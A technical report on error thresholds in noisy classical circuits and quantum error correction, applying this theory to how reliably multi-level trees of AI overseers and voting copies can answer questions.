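| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |
| 11 | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| 101 | 43.8% | 45.0% |

For circuits that reuse outputs, the right-hand column was still the best known limit when Unger reviewed the subject in 2010.

### Broadcasting on a tree

The same competition between branching and noise decides whether a message survives on its way down a tree. In the broadcasting problem, the root holds one bit and sends a copy to each of b children. Each copy flips with probability ε, and every child sends what it received to b children of its own. Someone then examines all the nodes at the bottom and tries to work out what the root sent. This is possible at any depth if

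b(1 − 2ε)² > 1.

If the left side is less than 1, the information goes to zero, because Sun's inequality applies to any collection of wires, not just a single output.

If the left side is greater than 1, counting the bottom nodes is enough. Suppose each node has three children and ε = 10%, and we score each bottom node +1 if it matches the root and −1 otherwise. The average total grows by a factor of 2.4 with each level. The total's standard deviation eventually grows at the same rate, because an early flip corrupts a whole branch, but the average stays at least 1.6 standard deviations above zero. The majority of the bottom nodes is therefore wrong less than 29% of the time at any depth, by Chebyshev's one-sided inequality. With ε at 25%, the average total grows by a factor of only 1.5 per level and the standard deviation by more than 1.7, so the message is eventually lost in the noise.

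With three children, the limit is again 21.1%. Broadcasting reaches this limit because the person who examines the bottom nodes can combine them without making mistakes. Formulas of three-input gates do not reach it, since the gates that combine the messages are as noisy as the rest.

Broadcasting resembles the way the root question's purpose passes from overseer to overseer down a deliberation tree. If each overseer asks ten subquestions, the noise limit is 34%. Suppose each handover reverses a yes-or-no instruction 10% of the time. Six levels down, an overseer has the instruction right only 63% of the time. The million overseers at that level could together recover it almost perfectly if most of the early handovers went well, but each of them sees only one copy.

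### The price of reliability

Formulas need more layers when their gates are noisy. By the signal-decay argument, a function of n inputs needs at least about log n / log(k(1 − 2ε)²) layers, compared with log n / log k when the gates are perfect. For three-input gates (k = 3) with ε at 10%, the noisy bound is 68% higher. The true increase may be much larger. With ε at 0.1%, Hajek and Weller calculated that von Neumann's method uses about 31% of the layers for voting, whereas the best proof at the time showed only that 0.2% was necessary.

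Close to the threshold, the tree becomes impractically large. Pippenger estimated that if ε is below 1/6 by a small amount δ, each layer of calculation needs about (1/3δ) · ln(1/δ) layers of voting in the worst case. One percentage point below 1/6, this comes to about 150 layers, each of which requires three copies of everything beneath it. A tree of practical size therefore needs gates with error rates far below the threshold.

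Circuits that reuse outputs need far fewer gates, but some functions still require redundancy that grows with their size. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991) proved this for parity, which reports whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had announced the result in 1977, but their proof contained an error.

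Both proofs treat some of each gate's noise as if it occurred on the input wires. If m wires carry an input bit into the circuit and each flips with probability δ, all m flip together with probability δ^m, and the circuit then has no way to tell what the bit was. Reversing any one bit reverses the parity, so the designer has to make such an event very unlikely for all n bits at once. If the circuit may be wrong with probability at most p, the average number of wires per input must be at least

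[ln(2n) − ln ln(1/(1 − 2p))] / ln(k/ε).

For three-input gates with ε at 1% and p at 10%, this is 2.8 wires per input for a million inputs and 5.2 for a trillion. The number of gates needed to compute parity must therefore grow at least as fast as n log n, whereas with perfect gates it could be proportional to n.

This is the worst case. Pippenger and colleagues note that a broad class of functions needs only a constant factor more gates. Many questions people ask, such as the choice between two transit designs, are also less fragile than parity.

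### What the theorems assume

The exact thresholds apply to gates that fail independently and at exactly the same known rate. If the rates differ, improving some gates can make a formula fail. *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible* (Unger, 2010) considers an adversary who can make any two-input gate in a formula perfect but must leave the others at an error rate α. For some α below 8.86%, the adversary can prevent the formula from computing almost any function, although it would work if every gate failed at rate α. The designer has to tune the restoring steps to a particular amount of noise, and unexpected improvements upset that tuning. Testing the gates first and using only similar ones avoids the problem. For three-input gates, if ε is only an upper limit on each gate's failure rate, Hajek and Weller's results show only that the threshold lies between 8.4% and 16.7%.

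Random failures also cancel earlier errors sometimes, which an adversary would not allow. In a model that Pippenger and McCann (2007), in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates*, studied, faults still strike independently, but an adversary who knows where they all are decides what each faulty component outputs. This is close to Christiano's mixture of benign and adversarial policies. The error after a three-way vote becomes

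ε + (1 − ε)(3η² − 2η³),

and repeated votes can hold it down only if ε is at most 1/9, or 11.1%. Above that rate, the error climbs towards 100%, where random noise would have stopped at 50%. Larger votes still help. Pippenger and McCann proved that a tree can preserve a bit against this adversary at any fault rate below one half if enough branches take part in each vote. For a rate of 49%, their proof requires about 106,000.

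That model still requires the faults to be independent. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* drops this requirement and limits the number of errors instead. In a short-circuit error, a gate outputs one of its inputs instead of the correct result. Any balanced formula of two-input gates with depth d has an equivalent of depth 4d + 10e that still works if an adversary makes up to e AND gates and e OR gates fail in this way on each path. For d = 6 and e = 1, the new depth is 34, which allows up to about 17 billion leaves.

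The wiring is fixed in all of these results. A failed gate sends a wrong bit upwards, but it can't change which gates exist or what they compute. In a deliberation tree, an overseer writes the subquestions, often after reading earlier answers, so one mistake can send a whole branch to work on the wrong problem.

Most of the theorems also restrict each message to a single bit. Tan and colleagues studied gates whose wires carry one of q symbols and whose failures are equally likely to produce any wrong symbol. As the number of inputs per gate grows, the tolerable error rate approaches (q − 1)/q, which is 90% for ten symbols, because the correct inputs all agree and the wrong ones are split among several symbols. With only three inputs, the rates they could prove show no such gain, at 1/6 for three symbols and 2/15 for five. A third symbol helps more when it means "error". Two-input gates that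 can output 0, 1 or "error" can compute reliably up to ε = 1/6, nearly twice the limit for two-input gates without the third symbol. An overseer who reports being stuck instead of guessing gives the reader the same kind of signal.

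## What does the quantum threshold theorem add?

Von Neumann's voting can't work on qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, because it requires making three copies and reading them. A circuit can do both freely with ordinary bits. A qubit's state can be any weighted combination of 0 and 1, so small disturbances can shift it gradually. Measuring it destroys the combination and leaves a plain 0 or 1. Gottesman (2009), in *An Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, also gives the short proof that no operation can copy an unknown qubit.

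Quantum codes avoid both problems by spreading one qubit over a group of qubits, called a block, and checking only whether the qubits in the block agree. The simplest block stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. One measurement compares the first qubit with the second, and another compares the second with the third. If the first pair disagrees and the second pair agrees, the first qubit differs from the other two, and the machine flips it back. Neither measurement reveals whether the block stores a 0 or a 1. Errors can also occur in the sign between the two parts of the combination, and a block of nine qubits can correct both kinds.

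The same checks deal with gradual drift. If a qubit has turned slightly too far, the check usually finds nothing wrong, and checking returns the qubit to its correct state. Occasionally the check finds a complete flip, which the machine can undo. Theorists can therefore count separate faults, as von Neumann did, even though the physical disturbance is continuous.

Several groups proved a threshold theorem for quantum computers in the late 1990s. In Gottesman's version, there is an error rate p_T that does not depend on the length of the computation. If every noisy operation fails with probability below p_T, a computer built from noisy parts can run any computation of N operations and keep the output error within any chosen δ. This takes more qubits and time steps, but only by a polylogarithmic factor, meaning a fixed power of log(N/δ).

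### One code inside another

The proof uses concatenation, which means nesting one code inside another. Start with a code that corrects one error per block. Replace each operation of the original computation with a small circuit that does the same job on blocks and checks them for errors before and after. Gottesman proves that this circuit works correctly if it contains at most one fault. A failure therefore takes at least two. If each of its operations fails with probability p, and there are c possible pairs of operations, the circuit fails with probability at most

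p₁ = cp².

A circuit of 142 operations has about 10,000 pairs, so c would be 10,000.

It makes no difference to this argument what the original operations were made of. The engineer can therefore treat the new circuit as the computation to protect and replace each of its operations in the same way. To see what happens to the error, multiply both sides of the formula by c, which gives cp₁ = (cp)². Each level of nesting squares the quantity cp, so after k levels the error rate is at most

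p_k = (1/c)(cp)^(2^k).

Repeated squaring shrinks cp extremely fast if it is below 1 and makes it grow if it is above 1, so this argument gives a threshold of 1/c, or 0.01% in the example. The table shows the bound for error rates at one tenth of that threshold and 10% above it.

| Levels of nesting | p = 0.001% | p = 0.011% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
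| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 10⁻²⁰ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻² |

The right-hand column is an upper bound, so it shows only that the proof fails there. The machine may still work, because many pairs of faults do no harm. Counting only the harmful pairs for a code with seven qubits per block gives a threshold of at least 2.73 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to about 37,000 harmful pairs.

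In von Neumann's tripling scheme, the voting gates' own error rate sets a floor on the overall error rate. Concatenation avoids this floor because each level rebuilds the checking operations as well as the computing ones, so the checks also become more reliable. A deliberation tree that alternated steps adding capability with steps adding reliability would need its checkers to improve in the same way. In the quantum scheme, the exception is the ordinary computer that interprets the measurements, which has to be reliable already. Gottesman counts faults in preparing, storing, operating on and measuring qubits, but not in this computer.

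The squaring also explains why the work per operation grows slowly as computations get longer. Suppose each level replaces one operation with 100. In the left-hand column of the table, three levels give an error rate of 10⁻¹², so a computation of a billion operations fails at most 0.1% of the time. With 100 times as much work per operation, a fourth level lowers the error rate to 10⁻²⁰, so a computation can be 100 million times as long with the same chance of failure. In general, the work per operation grows roughly as the 6.6th power of the logarithm of the computation's length, since 2^6.6 is about 100. In von Neumann's tripling scheme, the work grew exponentially with the circuit's depth.

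Slow growth does not make the scheme cheap. Three levels already turn each operation into a million.

### Keeping faults from spreading

The squaring in cp² depends on the design rule that one fault must not leave more than one error in any block. If the failure of a single operation could put two errors in a block, the code could not correct them, and the block would fail with a probability of about p or more. Nesting would then not reduce the error rate, however small p was.

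The simplest way to follow the rule is to let the qubits in a block interact only with their counterparts in another block. To combine two seven-qubit blocks, the machine applies one gate to the first qubit of each block, a second gate to the second qubit of each, and so on. If the third gate fails, it may corrupt the third qubit in both blocks, but each block then has only one error, which the next check can repair.

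Some necessary operations can't work this way. For these, the machine prepares blocks of extra qubits in a known state and lets them interact briefly with the data. Preparing a block takes gates between its qubits, so one fault can spread to several of them. But the blocks contain no data yet, so the machine can compare them with each other and discard any that look wrong. Because it prepares them separately, a bad block gets through only if errors in two blocks cancel in the comparison, which takes at least two faults.

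Christiano expected overseers to need discussion before a vote, and that discussion is an interaction inside the block. If two overseers accept the third's mistaken draft, a single fault produces three wrong votes.

Error correction also needs parallel work, because qubits decay even when idle. Suppose a resting qubit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in each time step, and a machine with a million qubits can check only one per step. Each qubit then waits a million steps between checks, and about 63% go wrong in that time. A larger machine must therefore check more qubits at once.

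The machine also needs fresh helper qubits throughout the computation, because a helper prepared at the start would have gathered many errors by the time the machine used it. A fault may corrupt a qubit but must not remove it permanently, because the machine has to be able to return that qubit, or a replacement, to a usable state.

### How strongly may faults be correlated?

Nesting raises a problem even if all the physical faults are independent. The check between two consecutive operations belongs to both of their circuits, so the same faults could spoil both. Failures at the next level up are therefore slightly correlated, and a proof that assumed independence would break down after one step. Gottesman uses a weaker assumption that still holds at every level, called local stochastic noise. For any r operations one cares to name, the probability that all of them fail must be at most

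ε^r.

Independent faults satisfy this condition, but so do many other kinds of faults. An adversary may decide what goes wrong at each faulty operation, coordinate the errors, and even prevent some faults if that does more damage. Pippenger and McCann's adversary had no such influence over where faults occurred.

The condition therefore allows small groups of components to fail together. Two components that always fail as a pair, once in a million runs, meet it with ε = 0.1%. But the equivalent error rate rises quickly with the size of the group. Ten copies of an overseer who all fail on the same one question in a thousand would count as ε = 50%.

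Correlations between physical faults often weaken with distance, and the theorem can allow them if they weaken fast enough. The chance of faults at every member of a large group must still fall exponentially as the group grows. Gottesman explains why a slower decline is not enough. If the chance that n qubits fail together were 1/n², a computer with a million qubits would lose all of them simultaneously about once every 10¹² steps. No code can recover from that, and making the computer ten times larger would make it only a hundred times less likely.

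Some versions of the theorem also cover small systematic errors, such as turning a qubit slightly too far every time. They limit the strength of the disturbance instead of the probability of a fault, so they can tolerate a small error in every component.

Stronger assumptions about noise allow a higher threshold. By 2007, the highest threshold proved for adversarial local stochastic noise was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. Emanuel Knill had proposed a different scheme that tests helper qubits with codes that only detect errors, and starts again whenever a check finds one. Detecting an error is easier than correcting it. Knill's simulations suggested that this scheme could tolerate error rates of several per cent, although it would throw away most of its attempts.

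*Accuracy Threshold for Postselected Quantum Computation* (Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, 2007) proved that the threshold for Knill's scheme is at least 1.04 × 10⁻³. This is more than five times the earlier figure, but only about 1/160 of the limit of 1/6 for three-input classical gates. The proof covers independent noise and some local correlations, but not adversaries who coordinate across the whole circuit, because they can exploit the discarding.

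For example, suppose a preparation takes 1,002 operations, each of which may fail up to 0.1% of the time. In one run in a million, the adversary makes two particular operations fail in ways that hide each other from the checks. In every other run, the adversary causes a single fault at one of the other 1,000 operations, chosen at random, and the checks detect it. No operation fails more than 0.1% of the time, and no pair fails together more than once in a million runs, so this is local stochastic noise with ε = 0.1%. Yet the machine discards every run except the one in a million with the hidden error, so all the helper qubits it accepts are bad. A machine that corrected single faults instead of discarding those runs would go wrong only once in a million runs.

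An overseer takes a similar risk by keeping only the answers in which no checker can find a mistake. If someone is trying to mislead the reader, the surviving answers may be the ones with the best-hidden mistakes.

### Measuring whether a machine is below threshold

Real machines have many kinds of error, so an engineer can't simply compare one measured ε with p_T. Instead, experimenters make the code larger and see whether the protected qubit improves. The size of a code is its distance d, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can turn one stored value into another. A code of distance 3 corrects one error, distance 5 corrects two, and distance 7 corrects three. In general it takes (d + 1)/2 errors to defeat the code, so the chance of losing the stored value in one round of checks, called the logical error rate, is roughly proportional to

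(p/p_T)^((d+1)/2).

Increasing the distance by two adds one to the exponent. The logical error rate should therefore fall by the factor

Λ = p_T/p

at each step. Unlike concatenation, which doubles the exponent each time, this method keeps one code and enlarges it.

A value of Λ above 1 means that the larger code is better, and *Discovering correlated error mechanisms* (2026) uses this as its criterion for being below threshold. Two code sizes give only one value of Λ, but *Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025) adds that Λ should stay about the same from one distance to the next if the error is falling exponentially. Experimenters could test a deliberation tree the same way, by increasing the number of overseers in each vote and measuring how the final error changes.

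Early quantum results were marginal. In one experiment listed in *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* (2025), going from distance 3 to distance 5 reduced the logical error rate only from 3.028% to 2.914% per round, a factor of 1.04. Google reported the first definitive demonstration in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), which compared distances 3, 5 and 7 on a superconducting chip and measured a Λ of 2.14. The largest code used 101 qubits, had a logical error rate of 0.143% per round, and preserved its stored value 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit on the chip.

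The team also added errors on purpose. As the noise increased, the advantage of the larger codes shrank, until the error curves for all three distances crossed. At the crossing, about 20% of checks detected an error, compared with 8% to 9% without the added noise. The crossing is more direct evidence of a threshold than a single value of Λ.

In *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025), neutral-atom qubits also reached a factor of 2.14 between distances 3 and 5. That test lasted only four rounds, and the theoretical threshold is about 1.15 times lower for long runs, which would reduce the factor to about 1.9. An IBM chip showed the same kind of improvement in *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026), though only on selected patches, because its qubits varied in quality.

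The strongest result came in October 2026 from the company Quantinuum, whose Helios computer uses ions trapped by electric fields as qubits. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored a value for 20 rounds of checks and counted how often it was wrong at the end.

| Distance | Qubits | Runs | Failures | Logical error per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
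| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Fitting all three distances gives a Λ of 12 (uncertainty range 10 to 15). Taken separately, the two steps between distances give factors of about 14 and 8, but that difference could easily be chance because there were only three failures at distance 7. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, reported the lowest error rate as a record.

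Lavasani and colleagues also tested operations on pairs of protected qubits, and the error fell by a factor of about 9 between distances 3 and 5. At distance 5, an operation failed about 14 times less often than the same operation on unprotected qubits. A general-purpose quantum computer also needs a special kind of helper state, which the team has not yet demonstrated below threshold.

A high Λ greatly reduces the number of qubits a code needs. Many applications need logical error rates below 10⁻¹⁰. If Google's 2024 code kept improving by a factor of 2.14 per step, it would need distance 51 and about 5,200 qubits to reach that level. Quantinuum's code would need distance 17 and about 430 qubits if its factor of 12 held.

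### Drift, leaks and bursts

A machine can also move towards its threshold while it runs, because its settings gradually go out of tune. Engineers used to stop the computation to recalibrate. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), researchers at Google used the results of the error checks to train a program that continually adjusts more than a thousand settings. They tested this method by deliberately introducing drift. Combined with similar adjustments to the decoder, the program that interprets the checks, it made the logical error rate 3.5 times as stable. Together with other improvements, the fine-tuning reduced the distance-7 error to 0.077% per round, about half the 2024 figure.

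Correlated errors can do more damage than you would expect from their frequency. One source is leakage, in which a qubit moves into a physical state that represents neither 0 nor 1. Lavasani and colleagues explain that a leaked qubit can corrupt the qubits it interacts with, setting off a cascade of faults. Their machine's qubits are ions, and it uses laser pulses to return leaked ions to a normal state, which turns most leaks into ordinary errors that the code can correct. This reduced the logical error fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5, compared with only swapping old qubits for fresh ones at regular intervals. On Google's chip, removing leakage reduced the proportion of checks that reported an error by only 12% but raised Λ by 35%.

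In its 2024 experiments, Google also found a limit that larger codes could not remove. The team used a simpler code, which protects against only one kind of error at a time, to reach very low error rates at distances up to 29. Between distances 5 and 11, each step reduced the error by a factor of 8.4. Beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the error levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per round. In five and a half hours of operation there were six bursts of errors, each affecting about 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and the team did not know the cause.

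On an earlier chip, a different kind of burst had occurred about every ten seconds and kept the error near 10⁻⁶. The new floor was 10,000 times lower. *Beyond NISQ* (2025), a review of the path to larger machines, attributes the change to a qubit redesign that made those bursts much rarer. The improvement came from preventing shared failures, which extra copies could not have corrected.

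## Does a deliberation tree have an error threshold of its own?

Neither von Neumann's circuits nor quantum codes settle whether a deliberation tree has an error threshold, because the tree branches for a different reason. In a noise-tolerant circuit, the inputs to a voting gate are copies of one signal. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) points out that the agents below a node of an agent tree work on different subtasks, so branching alone supplies no redundancy. The tree has to get redundancy by asking the same question more than once, and whether it has a threshold depends on how it does that.

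A simple model can answer this question. The model and its numbers were worked out for this report and are not a published theorem; results from the literature are credited by name. Each overseer asks b subquestions, and one wrong subanswer makes the overseer's reply wrong. Even when all the subanswers are correct, the overseer fails with probability at most ε. All errors are independent. Let q be the probability that an answer is wrong when it reaches the overseer who asked for it, and let q′ be the same probability one level further up.

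### Errors that nobody corrects

If one overseer answers each question, the earlier bound of 10p + ε becomes

q′ ≤ ε + bq.

The bound grows at every level, and at the root it includes one ε for every node in the tree. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) proves the same thing for a chain of steps that must all succeed. The chain is never more reliable than its weakest step, and in the worst case its error is the sum of the steps' errors.

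Real readers ignore or survive some of the mistakes they receive. Suppose only a share s of wrong subanswers changes the reply. The recursion becomes

q′ ≤ ε + sbq,

and if sb is below 1, q settles at

ε / (1 − sb).

A mistake made j levels below the root reaches the root with probability s^j, and b^j overseers at that level could make one. Their combined contribution is ε(sb)^j, which shrinks with distance from the root if sb is below 1. The product sb is like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic.

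With ten subquestions and ε at 0.1%, the error settles at 0.2% if 5% of wrong subanswers matter, and at 1% if 9% do. If 10% matter, the error grows by 0.1 percentage points with every level, and if 20% matter, it roughly doubles each time. So even a tree without redundancy has a threshold, but it applies to the share of wrong subanswers that matter. More careful overseers reduce the error the tree settles at, but they don't affect whether it settles.

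How low s can be depends on the question. Adding up ten cost estimates can still identify the cheaper of two transit designs when several estimates are wrong, but a proof that relies on ten lemmas fails if any of them is false. Since an adversary would choose the wrong answers that matter, the rest of the model uses the earlier assumption that every wrong subanswer spoils the reply.

### Three separate subtrees

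Suppose we now send every subquestion to three overseers who don't see each other's work. Each overseer poses further subquestions, and each of those goes to three more overseers. We assume for now that something compares the three replies without error and passes on the majority answer.

A single reply is wrong with probability at most ε + bq. The triple vote squares this error and multiplies it by at most three, so

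q′ ≤ 3(ε + bq)².

It is easier to see where this leads by following x = ε + bq, the error of a single reply before the vote. One level further up,

x′ = ε + 3bx².

The error stops growing if x′ = x, which is a quadratic equation with the lower solution

x = (1 − √(1 − 12bε)) / 6b.

The square root is real only if

ε ≤ 1/(12b).

Below this limit, the error at the bottom of the tree is lower than the solution, and it never exceeds the solution at any depth. For ten subquestions, the limit is 1/120, or 0.83%. At exactly that rate, a single reply is wrong with probability 2ε. Half of that risk comes from the overseer and half from the subanswers.

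The table gives the bound on q, the error left after the vote, for a tree with ten subquestions per overseer.

| Levels below the overseers who vote | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.8% | ε = 1% | ε = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00030% | 0.019% | 0.030% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.00032% | 0.040% | 0.085% | 2.8% |
| 6 | 0.00032% | 0.047% | 0.15% | over 100% |
| 9 | 0.00032% | 0.050% | 0.36% | over 100% |
| 12 | 0.00032% | 0.052% | 8.7% | over 100% |
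| no limit | 0.00032% | 0.053% | over 100% | over 100% |

With ε at 0.1%, the error settles at about 3.2 in a million, only 6% more than three overseers would get with no subquestions. In the 1% column, ε is above the threshold, so the bound eventually diverges, but only after more than ten levels. In a six-level tree, the voted answer is still wrong at most 0.15% of the time. The threshold determines what happens in trees of unlimited depth, so in a tree that someone could build, ε might be slightly above it without much harm.

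The drawback of tripling is that it multiplies the subtrees. In the six-level tree, every bottom question gets 729 answers, and the number of overseers rises from 1.1 million to about 754 million. The root overseer still works alone and is wrong about 0.1% of the time. Von Neumann met the same limit when a result had to leave the circuit on one wire. Putting three overseers at the root as well lowers the final error to 3.2 in a million but triples the number of overseers again.

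The overhead is exponential in the depth, as it was in von Neumann's tripling scheme, but a tree's depth grows only with the logarithm of its size. If each question has ten subquestions, the total work grows roughly as the 1.48th power of the number of nodes. This is a lot of extra work, but not an absurd amount like von Neumann's 3¹⁶⁰ gates.

### How firm is the limit?

Given the assumptions, an ε below 1/(12b) is sufficient but not necessary for the tree to stay reliable. The algebra adds probabilities that overlap, but this accounts for very little of the slack in the bound. For ten subquestions, solving the same model exactly raises the limit only from 0.83% to 0.85%.

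Relaxing the model's assumptions can raise the limit far more. If only a share s of wrong subanswers matters, the limit rises to 1/(12sb), which is 4.2% for ten subquestions when one wrong subanswer in five matters. The model also counts a vote as lost whenever two replies are wrong, even if the two overseers made different mistakes and gave different answers. In that case the reader receives three different replies, knows that something has gone wrong, and can ask a fourth overseer.

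Larger votes help as well. With five copies, the vote fails only if three are wrong, so q′ ≤ 10(ε + bq)³, and for ten subquestions the limit rises to 3.8%. Nine copies are enough for overseers who fail 10% of the time, and the delivered error then stays below 0.25%. There is no ceiling short of a coin toss. Aksu shows that with perfect counting, the critical value for a majority vote is one half. If each of n independent voters is right with probability p above ½, the majority is wrong with probability at most

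exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

The 0.83% figure therefore applies to three-way votes, not to deliberation trees in general. Using more copies requires asking each bottom question more times. Over six levels, that means 15,625 times with five copies and 531,441 times with nine.

The kind of failure also matters. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) proves a recovery threshold for networks in which every failure is visible. An agent may abstain, a checker may return no verdict and a message may get lost, but whatever arrives is correct. These three failure rates affect the threshold separately, so a designer can't replace them with a single noise level.

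In the tree model, visible failures make voting unnecessary. An overseer who is stuck admits it, and the reader uses another copy's answer. A question then goes unanswered only if every copy is stuck. With two copies,

q′ ≤ (ε + bq)²,

where ε is now the chance of getting stuck. The limit is 1/(4b), or 2.5% for ten subquestions, and with three copies it is 12%. The same three overseers can thus tolerate about fifteen times as many failures when they admit to them as when they guess.

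### Copies that share their subanswers

Most of those 754 million overseers repeat work that others have already done. It would be much cheaper to collect each set of subanswers once and give the same set to all the copies who have to combine them. But then a wrong subanswer reaches every copy, and they may all agree on the same wrong reply. The vote repairs only mistakes made in the combining. For three copies,

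q′ ≤ 3ε² + bq.

The factor of b returns because voting makes each node's contribution smaller, but nothing removes an error once it gets past the vote. As a result, no fixed number of copies works at every depth. In the six-level tree with ε at 0.1%, an average of 3.3 votes fail, and if any one failure spoils the result, the root is wrong 96% of the time.

The number of copies can grow with the tree, though, and it can grow slowly. If there are n nodes and each vote fails with probability u, the whole tree fails with probability at most nu. This is at most a target δ if u is at most δ/n. Since adding copies reduces u exponentially, a number of copies per node proportional to log(n/δ) is enough.

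Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, worked out a version of this for long chains of language-model calls, and then ran one. At each step they keep sampling answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. The worst case is that all the wrong samples agree with each other. If a sample is right with probability p, the right answer then wins with probability

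1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

This is the formula for a gambler who plays until they are k units ahead or behind. Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by p/(1 − p). The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of votes grows as s ln s.

The formula also applies to a tree in which every node has to be right. When ε is 0.1%, the odds that a single vote is right are 999 to 1, so a decision made by a lead of three votes is wrong about once in a billion times. The tree with 1,111,111 nodes then fails about 0.1% of the time. Hardly any node needs more than three votes, so the whole tree takes about 3.3 million calls. Requiring a lead of four votes would give the same protection to a tree of nine levels, with 1.1 billion nodes.

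Less reliable overseers need a larger lead. The next table gives the smallest lead that keeps the six-level tree's failure rate to about one in a thousand.

| ε | Lead required | Average votes per node | Chance that the tree fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 | 0.11% |
| 1% | 5 | 5.1 | 0.012% |
| 10% | 10 | 12.5 | 0.032% |
| 30% | 25 | 62.5 | 0.07% |

The scheme without a fixed-size threshold, in which copies share subanswers, thus needs far fewer calls, 3.3 million against 754 million. Sharing only multiplies the work at each node, whereas separate subtrees multiply their copies from level to level. Sharing is therefore the more efficient way to get one large tree right. Separate subtrees are less vulnerable to a bad split of the problem, because each overseer splits it independently and one bad split spoils only one reply in three. Copies that share subanswers must also share the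 subquestions, so a bad split affects every copy. The copies can vote on the split as well, which at most doubles the number of votes that have to come out right.

Sharing also needs a weaker form of independence. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* that a process of L steps fails with probability at most Lε if the chance of a first mistake is at most ε in every state the process can reach. This holds even if each step depends on all the steps before it. The votes within a single step must still be independent, as must the randomness of any later comparisons.

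### Can a tree avoid the logarithm?

In some problems it can't. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, constructed a task in which an agent walks down a hidden path and chooses between two branches at every step. Each sample favours the correct branch by a margin γ, the gap between the probabilities of the right and the wrong answer. After a wrong turn, the samples look just as they would on the correct path, so nothing ever reveals the mistake. For an agent that samples only at its current position and can't go back, n steps need at least

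(n / 4γ²) · log(n / 8δ)

samples on average to keep the total failure rate below δ.

If overseers are wrong 40% of the time, γ is 0.2, and a path of 1,111,111 steps with a failure rate of 0.1% requires at least 117 samples per step. Voting with a fixed lead takes about 260, so no other sampling method under these rules could reduce that number by much more than half.

How much repetition a deliberation tree needs depends partly on how its subanswers are combined. *When Is Amplification Necessary for Composition in Randomized Query Complexity?* (2020) considers procedures whose queries may each return a wrong answer up to a third of the time. Repeating each of n queries about log n times always suffices. This extra factor is unnecessary for OR, which asks whether at least one answer is yes, but necessary for parity and majority. Someone searching a log file for one suspicious line can devote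 most of the repetitions to lines that looked suspicious the first time. In a parity calculation every answer matters equally, so there is no smaller set of queries to focus on.

A reliable check also removes the logarithm. If an overseer's answer can be tested before anyone uses it, the tree can simply ask again until an answer passes. With a perfect test that costs c times as much as an answer, Zhao and colleagues give the average cost of n steps as

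n(1 + c)/(1 − ε),

and the error is zero. More checking isn't always better value, either. If a perfect test can cover a whole stretch of a chain at a fixed price, it pays to test less often and redo the stretch when the test fails. With ε at 0.1% and a test that costs the same as one answer, the best interval is 31 steps. The checks and repeated work then add about 6% to the cost, compared with 100% for testing every step.

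Most checks make mistakes of their own. Aksu describes their effect in terms of odds. If a checker accepts right answers with probability β and wrong answers with probability α, then acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

Λ = β/α.

Zhao and colleagues derive the same rule for repeated checks. Suppose overseers are wrong 1% of the time, and each checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 19. Six acceptances raise those odds from 99 to 1 to about 4.7 billion to 1, and the six-level tree then fails about 0.02% of the time. Finding an answer that passes all six checks takes an average of 1.4 attempts per question. The checkers must err independently, a condition that is hard to meet when they all read the same text. If checkers accept right and wrong answers at the same rate, repeated checks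 don't change the odds.

### When the counting goes wrong

All the votes so far had a perfect counter. Let each count now return the wrong answer with probability v, independently of everything else. With three separate subtrees, the recursion becomes

q′ ≤ v + 3(ε + bq)²,

and the error of a single reply follows

x′ = (ε + bv) + 3bx².

This is the earlier equation with ε + bv in place of ε, so the condition for stability is

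ε + bv ≤ 1/(12b).

A counting error weighs b times as heavily as an overseer's own error, because every overseer depends on b counts. If counters are as unreliable as overseers, the limit for ten subquestions drops from 0.83% to 0.076%. If overseers fail 0.1% of the time, counters must be more reliable than they are, failing less than 0.073% of the time. With the same overseers and counters that fail 0.01% of the time, the delivered error is 114 in a million, compared with 3.2 in a million under perfect counting. Most of that error comes from the last count.

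With three subquestions and v = ε, the condition is 4ε ≤ 1/36, or

ε ≤ 1/144 ≈ 0.69%.

This is close to the limit of 0.73% that von Neumann found for his tripling scheme, because his calculation has the same structure. His majority gates have three inputs, and the same kind of gate both calculates and votes, so b is 3 and v equals ε. His calculation is slightly more exact because the simple bound counts the case of three wrong replies more than once and leaves out the cases where a faulty counter turns a wrong majority into a right answer. Correcting for both gives his figure.

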